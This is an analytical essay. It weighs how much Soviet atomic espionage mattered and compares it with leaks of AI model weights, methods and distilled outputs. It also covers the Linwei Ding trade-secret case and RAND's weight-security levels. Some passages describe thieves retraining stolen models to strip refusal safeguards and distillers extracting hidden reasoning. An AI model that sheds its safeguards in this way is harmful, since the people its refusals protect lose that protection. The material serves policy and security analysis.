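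Judging what the spies did requires comparing the actual Soviet test in August 1949 with a first test in 1951 or 1952, the dates Carnegie Quarterly gave for a Soviet bomb without espionage. Espionage probably saved the Soviets less time than that, so the comparison gives an upper limit on how much the extra years of monopoly could plausibly have mattered.

By the US Department of Energy's count, the United States had 170 bombs in 1949 and 438 in 1951. If North Korea had still invaded in June 1950, its Soviet ally would have had no atomic weapons.

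Without stolen information, the monopoly might also have ended more abruptly. If only the bomb's design had been delayed, Soviet reactors would have kept making plutonium. At one bomb's worth every eight weeks, they would have made enough for about a dozen bombs by August 1951. The Soviet Union could then have gone from no bombs to a dozen within months of its first test, instead of adding them one at a time.

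### Why an expected shift in power can cause war

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 points. The stronger one would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 50 per cent chance once the weaker one has armed. Each side loses 10 points in a war, whoever wins. The stronger country can therefore expect 80 − 10 = 70 points from fighting today.

If the stronger country waits, the weaker country could later expect 50 − 10 = 40 points from a war and will refuse any settlement that gives it less. That leaves at most 60 for the stronger country, so it does better by attacking now. The weaker country would promise it 70 points for ever to avoid a war today, which would leave the weaker country with only 20 − 10 = 10. But once the weaker country has armed, it has no reason to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

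In this simple version, the stronger country attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the fall is 30 points and the combined costs are 20, so it attacks. If war cost each side 20 points instead, the stronger country could expect only 60 from attacking and as much as 70 from waiting, so it would wait. This calculation leaves out anything the stronger country could gain before the shift, but that omission matters little if the dispute will last for decades.

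Debs and Monteiro (2014), two political scientists at Yale, pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If the other side can see that decision being made, it can prevent the arming by threatening to attack. Secrecy makes the situation dangerous, because a country may hope to arm unseen and present its rival with a finished weapon, and a rival that knows this may attack on weak evidence. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a short explanation of the theory from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Iran, which says its nuclear programme is peaceful but would say the same if it were building a bomb.

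The Soviet project was only partly secret. American leaders knew it existed but thought it would not produce a bomb until about 1953, and Stalin pressed on although he knew they might find out more. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) explains such cases by the harm an attacker would suffer. A threat of preventive war works only if carrying it out would hurt the attacker less than letting the other country have the bomb. A country with strong conventional forces can do an attacker a lot of harm, so it rarely faces a credible threat. In the example above, such a country raises the cost of war from 10 points to 20.

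Debs and Monteiro find that every state that built the bomb without a powerful protector was strong compared with its enemies. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* lists the Soviet Union among the cases that support the theory. On this reasoning, the Soviet army protected the bomb project because an American attack would have led to a war too damaging for the United States. Two more years of monopoly would have increased the danger of war mainly if they had made an attack much less damaging for the United States.

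### Would a larger arsenal have tempted Washington?

The case that espionage made the world safer starts with the growth of the American arsenal. In 1948 an advocate of preventive war had to explain how fifty bombs could defeat the Soviet Union. By 1951 the United States had more than four hundred, and its troops were fighting a communist army in Korea. If the Soviet Union had still had no bomb, the CIA's most probable date for its first one would have been two years away, and the last chance to attack without fear of atomic retaliation would have seemed near. Some of the officers who called for war in 1950, when the Soviet Union already had a few bombs, would presumably have argued harder if it had had none.

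American planners were less optimistic. In December 1949 the Joint Chiefs approved the war plan Offtackle, which remained in force for two years, almost exactly the period in question. According to Holloway's summary, the planners expected that atomic bombing would not stop the Soviet offensives and that the Western allies would lose most of continental Europe. The allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, build up their forces and fight their way back, much as they had against Germany.

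The planners allowed for some Soviet air attacks on the United States, but the loss of Western Europe did not depend on the Soviet Union having atomic bombs. More American bombs would have reduced American losses in a preventive war, though probably not by enough to change the decision. Truman's government had also rejected such a war on moral and political grounds, most of them unrelated to retaliation. It refused to attack both during the monopoly and afterwards, when it had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful. This is good evidence that two more years of monopoly would not have led to a planned attack.

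A longer monopoly might still have led to war if a president with four hundred bombs, facing a Soviet Union with none, had issued an ultimatum and Stalin had refused it. Scholars dispute whether nuclear superiority makes threats more effective. Avey quotes the political scientist Robert Pape, who thought that when only one side has nuclear weapons, "coercive success is virtually assured". Avey also cites Matthew Kroenig's finding that the side with the larger arsenal tends to win crises. But Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser argue that nuclear weapons are good for self-defense and poor for forcing others to act.

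The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) also takes the sceptical side. It examines four crises that believers in superiority often cite, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. All four had nuclear powers on opposing sides, so they are weak evidence of what a country with a monopoly could achieve. A better guide is the period from 1945 to 1949, when Stalin usually responded to atomic pressure by refusing to compromise. If Stalin had refused an ultimatum, Truman would have had to back down or start a war he had hoped to avoid. War seems more likely to have started this way than through a decision to attack without warning, but Truman never issued such an ultimatum during the four years of the monopoly.

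### When did mutual fear begin?

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades since 1945 the "long peace", because the United States and the Soviet Union had never fought each other directly despite their hostility. He offered several explanations, including the simplicity of a world with two great powers and the spy satellites that let each watch the other. He also thought nuclear weapons had made leaders on both sides more cautious. If he was right, the spies may have helped keep the peace by helping the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner.

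According to Lebow and Stein's *Deterrence and the Cold War*, most politicians, generals and academic strategists believe that the American arsenal restrained the Soviet Union, while critics regard nuclear weapons as a root cause of the conflict. Even someone who accepts Gaddis's view of nuclear weapons should not credit the spies with forty years of peace, because without them the Soviet Union would still have had the bomb for all but the first year or two of that time.

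There was also little mutual fear in 1950 or 1951. According to Holloway, neither country's military planners then thought atomic bombs alone could win a world war. He dates the change to the mid-1950s, after both countries had tested hydrogen bombs. The American test of November 1952 yielded 10 megatons, slightly more than the whole American stockpile of 1950. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgii Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization".

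At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that a major war would destroy the Northern Hemisphere because winds would spread the fallout. Nikita Khrushchev, who soon came to dominate the Soviet leadership, recalled going home encouraged because he had realised that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". By then each government knew that nuclear war was unacceptable, and each knew that the others knew it. This mattered because a government is less likely to strike first in a crisis if it believes that its enemy also wants to avoid war.

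*Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks*, a study by the American defence research institute CSBA, likewise describes how the idea that nuclear weapons were unusable gradually became the conventional wisdom, especially after the Soviet Union reached rough parity. Brodie had written at the start of the nuclear age that from then on the armed forces' "chief purpose must be to avert" wars, but governments took much longer to accept this.

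The spies may have slightly hastened the shared understanding reached at the Geneva summit. If the whole Soviet programme had run two years late, the hydrogen bomb it tested in November 1955 might have come in late 1957. The United States could then have had hydrogen bombs for some years while the Soviet Union had only a small number of atomic ones. But the American hydrogen bomb would probably have come later too, because the Soviet test of 1949 made the project urgent. Stalin's death in March 1953, which had nothing to do with the spies, also did much to make the summit possible.

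### Stalin, Mao and the arms race

The opposing argument, that the early Soviet bomb made the Cold War more dangerous, starts with Stalin's caution before he had it. Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives several examples besides Berlin and Iran. From 1945 to 1947 Stalin held back the French and Italian communists and gave the Greek communists only limited support. In 1946 he demanded a change in control of the Turkish Straits, the passage from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean, but did not press the demand when Turkey refused with Western backing. In 1950, once he had the bomb, he approved the invasion of South Korea.

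The bomb was probably one of his lesser reasons for that decision, but it may have had a clearer effect in October 1950, when China's leaders were debating whether to send troops to save North Korea. Holloway reports that opponents feared the United States would use atomic bombs. Supporters replied that China's alliance with the Soviet Union, which now had the bomb, would deter the Americans.

At its late-1949 production rate, the Soviet Union would have had about seven bombs by then, and it had no proven way to drop them from an aircraft. Even so, the Soviet bomb gave supporters of intervention an argument. China's entry turned a war that the United Nations forces were close to winning into one that lasted until July 1953. If the bomb decided the debate, the spies share responsibility for much of the killing after October 1950, even if they had no effect on North Korea's invasion.

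China might well have entered the war anyway. Mao had promised troops in May, and countries without nuclear weapons fight nuclear powers more often than one might expect. In a standard list of conflicts from 1945 to 2010, Avey counts sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state and nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. He argues that a weak country poses little danger to a nuclear power's survival, so the nuclear power would gain little by using the bomb and would suffer politically for it. China could drive American troops out of Korea but could not threaten the United States itself. The Soviet Union had to be more careful because it could overrun Western Europe. If Avey is right, a longer monopoly would have restrained Stalin more than Mao.

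The early Soviet test also brought forward the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Federation of American Scientists mostly blames Teller for that weapon, and suggests that without him it might have come later and "under better political controls". A first Soviet test in 1951 could have allowed a similar delay. But governments do not necessarily use extra time to negotiate, and Soviet scientists had been expanding their own hydrogen bomb research since 1948. Most of the money for American rearmament came after the invasion of South Korea, so the spies should be blamed for that spending only to the extent that they made the invasion more likely.

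It is harder to say whether the early bomb deepened distrust. If the monopoly had made Stalin stubborn as well as cautious, as Holloway argues, ending it should have made him bolder but also easier to negotiate with. He did become bolder in Korea, but he showed little sign of becoming more willing to compromise before he died. The discovery of the spies damaged relations, but Gouzenko's defection had exposed Soviet spying four years before the test, and Americans would have resented the theft even if it had saved Moscow no time.

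### Would the United States have used atomic bombs in Korea?

In July 1950 Truman sent B-29s capable of carrying atomic bombs to Britain and to Guam, an American island in the Pacific, but he kept the bombs at home. On 30 November, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, he gave reporters the impression that the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, could decide whether to use the bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to seek reassurance that MacArthur could not. In April 1951 Truman sent bombers to Guam again, this time with atomic weapons, the first to leave the United States since 1945. He sent them in case the Soviet Union entered the war, and withdrew them in July.

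Holloway concludes that Truman never seriously considered using the bomb in Korea. The Pentagon and the State Department studied the idea several times and kept finding difficulties. As the table shows, most of those difficulties would have existed even if the US had still had a monopoly.

| Reason not to use the bomb | Would it have applied under a monopoly? |
|---|---|
| Korea had few good targets, and enemy troops could disperse | Yes |
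| Bombs near the front might kill United Nations troops | Yes |
| Bombing Manchuria or Chinese cities would widen the war | Yes, but the Soviet Union could not have replied with atomic bombs |
| America's NATO allies strongly opposed it | Mostly, since the Soviet army could still have invaded them |
| Using it against Asians again might damage the American position in Asia | Yes |
| Truman did not want to use it again | Yes |

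The Soviet bomb strengthened two of these reasons, but none of them depended on it, so Truman would probably have made the same choice without it. The risk of a different choice would have been greatest in the winter of 1950–51, when American troops were retreating and the public might have demanded something drastic. A monopoly might also have kept China out of the war, which would then have ended before the question became urgent.

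Eisenhower was more willing to use the bomb. In February 1953, when the Soviet Union had a small stockpile, he told his advisers to consider tactical atomic weapons in Korea. A month later he said to them that the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons somehow had to be destroyed. His administration hinted that it might use them, and he later claimed that the hints had brought about the armistice. Russian documents suggest that Stalin's death was more important.

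The taboo Eisenhower complained of was still new. Holloway says people began to distinguish nuclear weapons from ordinary ones only at the end of the 1940s. If Truman had used a few atomic bombs in Korea and suffered no retaliation, later presidents might have regarded them as normal weapons, perhaps even after their enemies had them too. This is one of the better arguments for an early end to the monopoly, because the damage to the taboo could have lasted much longer than the monopoly. But it assumes that Truman would have used the bomb in Korea, and most of the evidence suggests he would have refused.

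### A break-even sum

The opposing risks can go into a simple sum. Let k be the cost of a preventive war compared with a Korea-sized war, d the amount by which the leak raised the chance of a Korea-sized war, and T the number of years of monopoly it removed. Suppose also that each of those years would have carried a chance h of preventive war. Counting a Korea-sized war as one unit of cost, the leak adds an expected cost of d and removes one of about h × T × k. The two are equal when

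h = d / (k × T).

If a preventive war would do ten times as much harm as a Korea-sized war, and the leak raised the chance of the smaller war by 30 percentage points and removed two years of monopoly, then the break-even yearly chance of preventive war is h = 0.30 / (10 × 2), or 1.5 per cent. The leak reduced the expected harm from war if the actual yearly chance was higher than that, and increased it if the chance was lower.

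All these numbers are illustrative, but a ratio of ten is not unreasonably high. By common estimates, the Korean War killed between two and three million people, so the preventive war would have to kill 20 to 30 million to reach that ratio. Harmon and colleagues expected up to 2.7 million deaths from the bombing of Soviet cities alone, and a war for Europe would have followed. The next table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

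| Cost of preventive war, in Korea-sized wars | Rise in chance of a Korea-sized war | Years of monopoly removed | Break-even chance of preventive war per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 2 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 30 points | 3 | 1% |
| 10 | 30 points | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 points | 2 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10 points | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 30 points | 2 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 50 points | 1 | 10% |

A rise of 30 points looks high, since Stalin had stronger reasons than the bomb for approving the invasion, and a saving of two years looks slightly long. A rise of 10 points and a saving of one year seem closer to the evidence, and they give a break-even chance of 1 per cent a year.

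American officials took the idea of preventive war seriously until about 1954, when the United States was still far ahead. The formula also wrongly assumes that the chance of such a war fell to zero once the Soviet Union had a bomb. If the Soviet test only halved the yearly chance, the break-even figure doubles. With a rise of 10 points and one year saved, the chance under the monopoly would then have to be 2 per cent a year.

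Later effects could outweigh all of this. Suppose the faster arms race raised the chance of a war between two countries with hydrogen bombs by one percentage point, and that such a war would be a hundred times as harmful as the Korean War. That adds expected harm equal to one Korean War, more than three times as much as the 30-point rise in the chance of a Korea-sized war adds. The 1.5 per cent in the first row becomes (0.30 + 1) / 20, or 6.5 per cent. If the early bomb instead lowered the chance of a hydrogen-bomb war by one point, because leaders learned caution sooner, the leak would have been worthwhile even with no chance of preventive war. Nobody can estimate these effects to within a percentage point, or even say which of them was larger.

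### What can one history prove?

The United States did not start a preventive war during its four years of monopoly, but we can infer little from this about the yearly chance that it would. If the chance had been 1.5 per cent a year, the probability of four peaceful years would have been about 94 per cent. Even at 10 per cent a year, it would have been about 66 per cent. The documents are more informative because they record what Truman and his advisers considered and why they decided against preventive war. They suggest that the yearly chance was low, but we cannot tell from them whether it was half a per cent or 2 per cent, and the calculation depends on that difference.

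The same caution applies to the rest of the Cold War. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* considers American alarm about nuclear weapons out of proportion to the danger, and cites almost seventy years without their use. But a world that had narrowly escaped nuclear war several times would have the same record. The study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment notes that removing a threat may also destroy the evidence that it was real. If the Soviet bomb stopped an American attack in 1951, historians would have no attack order to find.

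Hall was right that a monopoly could be dangerous, and his argument would be strong if the choice had been between a Soviet bomb and a permanent American monopoly. But he and the other spies probably shortened the monopoly by only a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the West "was not inclined to exploit its window of opportunity". Having the bomb early may have encouraged Stalin to approve the Korean War and helped to persuade China to join it. The spies probably made the early 1950s somewhat more dangerous, though even a small chance that a longer monopoly would have led to a much larger war would reverse that judgement.

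## What would a stolen AI model give the thief?

Soviet spies supplied a working bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and make plutonium before it could use the design. A company or government that obtains part of a rival's AI work will also lack some of what it needs. The table shows how this varies with what has leaked. Its last column gives rough judgements of how long the gains last, because nobody has measured this.

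| What leaks | What the receiver can do at once | What it still lacks | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model and adapt it | Chips to run it for many users; the data and methods to train a successor | Probably months, until it could get an equally good model another way |
| Training methods and code | Skip failed experiments and train its own models more cheaply | Chips, data and engineers who understand the methods | Possibly years, if the methods also work for later models |
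| Distilled answers | Improve its own model at chosen tasks | The teacher's other abilities; a good model of its own to improve | Until the developer releases something better, unless the receiver can distil that too |
| An employee's knowledge | Ask what worked and what failed | The code and data; chips | As long as the knowledge stays current |

### Running a stolen model

To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, according to RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect weights. An expert might infer the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers and connections, from the weights. RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. At that price, a trillion tokens, or about 750 billion words, would have cost under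 $5 million, whereas training OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

A thief can run a stolen model on a small scale at first and expand as it gets more chips. Chinese developers would struggle to expand, because US export controls have left them with a large and growing shortage of computing power, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS. A stolen model could probably serve an intelligence agency or a few research teams long before it could serve the Chinese public.

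The thief could also retrain the model to remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and the developer could not monitor how the thief used the model or cut off access.

Selling access to the stolen model would be less attractive. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short informal essay by Banerjee, argues that the original developer could undercut the thief because it has more chips and lower costs. Selling access might also expose the thief, because a developer can train its model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects of running a copy.

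Banerjee also thinks a thief can learn a model's architecture from its weights, but little else about how the developer made it. The thief can adapt the stolen model, but to train a better one it needs the data, the methods and far more computing power. If free models are only a couple of months behind the best ones, as Banerjee supposes, stealing a released model puts the thief a couple of months ahead of anyone using a free one.

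An unreleased model could be worth much more, particularly if it speeds up AI research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, warns that China could use such models to strengthen its armed forces and economy, and also to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes research five times as fast. But the thief's shortage of chips would reduce this benefit, because researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run. If that part is w and the model speeds up everything else by a factor s, research as a whole speeds up by

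1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

Stolen weights would help most where chips are plentiful. As an invented example, if a stolen model made research five times as fast, 30 months of work would take 6, provided researchers never had to wait for chips. If half of those 30 months were spent waiting for chips, the work would still take 18 months, an overall speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

### Methods, and the case of Linwei Ding

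RAND expects a company to have more trouble keeping its methods secret than its weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file. An engineer can memorise an architecture, which many more people need to know to do their jobs. Hackers can also learn about methods without reaching the weights. The Cipher Brief reports that in 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed.

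The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account. The files included detailed designs for Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages from these files.

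While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. They also alleged that an intern used Ding's identity card to make it look as though Ding was in the office when he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets from Google and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, as the charge requires. Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

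Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The usual range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a serious theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

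In October, the US government also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions are a government decision and don't settle the question the espionage charges left open. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

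The trade secrets in the Ding case would have helped someone build and run an AI data centre, but they did not include a trained model. A company with the files might have saved years of design work, but it would still have needed a factory able to make the chips, or permission to buy similar ones, as well as the data and staff to train a model.

### Engineers who change jobs

An engineer who moves to a competitor takes skills and memories, including a sense of which approaches failed. California, where many leading AI companies are based, generally does not let employers forbid such moves. Trade-secret law still applies, so the engineer may use general skills but not confidential methods, and only what is confidential counts as AI leakage.

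In practice, the line between an engineer's experience and an employer's secrets is hard to police. Zhisuan mixed the two in a promotional document from November 2023. "We have experience with Google’s ten-thousand-card computational power platform," the company wrote, adding that it only needed to copy and improve on that platform. Any former Google engineer could have claimed the experience. Prosecutors could prove a crime because Ding had also copied files, which left records on Google's network. Someone who only remembered the designs would have been much harder to catch.

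An engineer who changes employers helps the new one most if it already has chips, data and a capable team, because a warning about a failed experiment is most useful to a team about to try the same thing. The engineer's knowledge goes out of date over time, because they no longer see what the old employer is doing.

### What distillation passes on

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a company that distils its own model can train the student on all these numbers. It can also use the activity inside the network, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the main American developers. An outsider usually gets only the finished text. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 60 per cent and another 30 per cent, the outsider sees only the word that was chosen.

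Outsiders therefore want the model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers, because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Developers now hide most of it for that reason, and much of the conflict over distillation since 2025 has been about attempts to obtain it.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This claim supports its campaign for export controls, but it is plausible because anyone who distills a model still has to train the new one.

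Teacher models also go out of date, so the student model's developer has to keep collecting outputs from newer ones. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a developer can follow the leader closely, but it depends on access that the leader is trying to block.

A distilled model may gain skills beyond the subjects covered in its training exchanges. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, in its own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when those exchanges contained little about either subject. The company attributes this to better general reasoning. It gives no measurements in the report, so outsiders cannot check how large the effect is. Anthropic's safeguards do not carry over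 to the distilled model.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

American companies and officials made increasingly large claims about distillation during 2026. In February, when Anthropic made its first accusations, Google said that one campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models (The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*). In June, Anthropic told US senators in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million responses (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026)).

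By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, more than nine times its February total for three companies combined. It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot and said it had found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. It had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use.

These counts of conversations do not measure how much the Chinese models improved. Some of the conversations also served Moonshot's customers. Anthropic says the company secretly passed almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, called the impact of the campaigns alleged in February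 "very mixed". Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without the exchanges, which only the Chinese companies could do.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* made a narrower claim on 30 September. It described attempts since July to extract hidden reasoning and linked a core group to Moonshot, but said the operators had not broken OpenAI's encryption or got into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and notes that OpenAI did not say how many attempts had worked.

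The US government went further than the companies. A White House memo in April alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale effort (ASIS International). In July the memo's author, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same day that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had copied his company's models.

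In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the fullest official accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

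The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek kept updating V3, which may explain some of the confusion, but the list cannot be right as it stands. The error does not show that the main accusation is false, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

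China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a normal practice that American companies also used, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. In July, Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation. In private talks that month, Chinese officials told the Americans they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm promises.

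The best evidence from outside the two governments and the companies is the Reuters investigation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese companies and universities widely used American models to produce training material. This supports the claim that distillation is common in China, but it does not confirm Anthropic's totals or show who controlled the fraudulent accounts.

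Another accusation came in October, when the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that the report relied largely on anonymous sources and that nobody had published account records or training data to support it. It adds that such accusations mostly concern breaches of service agreements and that no court has confirmed them. The public evidence for Ding's theft of trade secrets is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any of the distillation campaigns, although the campaigns may have mattered more.

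### How well can a company protect its weights?

The American accusations of 2026 are about distillation, and Ding's case was about data centres, but weights have leaked too. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta had given its LLaMA model to selected researchers in early 2023, and someone put the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Both leaks made the weights public, so neither gave one rival a secret advantage. A government that stole weights for its own use would try to hide the theft, so the lack of a public accusation is only weak evidence that this has never happened.

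RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a company's defences would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
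| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A company at level 3 should be able to stop an employee like Ding from copying its weights. Stopping someone like Fuchs, who had inside access and the backing of a foreign intelligence service, would require one of the two highest levels.

RAND's urgent recommendations were mostly ordinary security measures. It advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, watch for dishonest insiders and pay outside experts to test their defences. RAND thought companies could do most of this within about a year, but found in 2024 that they had not fully done it. It also recommended protecting the weights while the chips are using them, which is harder.

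RAND concluded that it was "currently not feasible" to protect a model connected to the internet from the strongest states. Developing and installing the necessary defences might take about five years, or until 2029 if companies had started at once. Companies could instead cut the model off from the internet, but then it could not serve customers.

One of RAND's suggestions is a compromise between the two, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because weights are much larger than answers. Copying a file of S bytes over a connection that carries B bits a second takes at least

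8S / B seconds.

Copying a two-terabyte file of model weights takes about four and a half hours at a billion bits a second, but about six months at a million. A 500-word answer is only about 3,000 bytes, so the slower connection could still carry about 3.6 million answers a day. A service with a hundred times as many users would need a connection a hundred times faster, and a thief using all of that capacity could copy the weights in less than two days. Limiting the connection speed is therefore most useful for a model that few people use, such as one the developer has not yet released.

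Developers' statements from 2026 mainly describe their defences against distillation. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts, built software to spot suspicious patterns of questions and shared what it learned with other companies. It told reporters that, on early evidence, its newest safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI has strengthened its protection of hidden reasoning and is extending it to versions of its models that other firms host. The three US agencies also advised companies to alter their models' answers slightly when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. None of these measures would stop an intruder or an employee from copying the weights, and none shows which of RAND's levels a company has reached.

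## What lessons have writers on AI drawn from the atomic leak?

Spies stole the bomb design from Los Alamos even though it was a guarded Army site in wartime. Writers on AI who draw lessons from this disagree about how much a leaked model would help a rival, and about whether a rival that could not steal one would do something worse.

### Can a leader count on its lead?

One proposal for AI is to make it more powerful first and leave most of the work on safety and control until just before it reaches general intelligence. This only works if the leading developer is far enough ahead to stop and do that work. The philosopher Toby Ord rejected the idea in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). His argument has three steps:

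1. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, a developer's key ideas would leak within about two months to two years.
2. Rivals would then be only just behind.
3. The leader would have almost no time left for safety, so safety research has to go on alongside the rest.

The figures in step 1 come from the atomic case. The British finished the MAUD report in July 1941, and by Ord's account Moscow had a summary that September. Soviet scientists learned from espionage in March 1943 that plutonium could be used in a bomb, about two years after an American team isolated it. But physicists in the United States had worked out the idea in May 1940, so that secret lasted nearly three years.

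Ord admits that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and that it had unusual advantages, such as possible recruits in communist societies. He guesses that spying will still work well for those who choose it. He suggests that a belief in open technology might now motivate some people to leak, as communism did then.

Step 2 is weaker. According to Ord's own list, the Soviet Union had very detailed information on the implosion bomb by October 1945, but it didn't test a copy until August 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, tested its first bomb in 1952. Both countries took years to build a bomb after learning how to design one. An AI company that already has chips and a good model might use a stolen idea far sooner, but that depends on the company and can't be inferred from the atomic case.

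Ord's conclusion still holds, because it follows from a weaker claim than the one he makes. A developer that leaves safety until the end must be confident of a long lead, and it can't be confident if spies may already have shortened that lead.

### Could an AI project copy Los Alamos?

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) asks what security an American "Manhattan Project for AI" would need. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that could do all the mental work people do. The article describes state hacking organisations with 1,000 or more staff, which could attack a project for years. Meanwhile, other teams could recruit employees, tamper with hardware, or study a building's power use for clues to a model's design.

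To stop them, the project would keep its computers in guarded buildings with no connection to outside networks, and check that suppliers had not hidden flaws in the parts. It would screen its staff and keep watching them. Two people would have to approve any risky task, a rule the US National Security Agency adopted after Edward Snowden leaked its files.

The article calls people the leakiest part of any secret project, but it overstates the security at Los Alamos. It says the staff were allowed no communication with the outside world, and it doesn't mention Hall, who contacted Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York, or Fuchs, who met his courier in Santa Fe.

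It also says nearly half of the top AI researchers, by some counts, come from China, so the project might be unable to give security clearances to many of the people it wanted. The atomic spy cases suggest nationality is a poor guide to loyalty, since Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all Americans. Suspicion can also do harm. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven claims that he was a spy, and he went on to build missiles for China.

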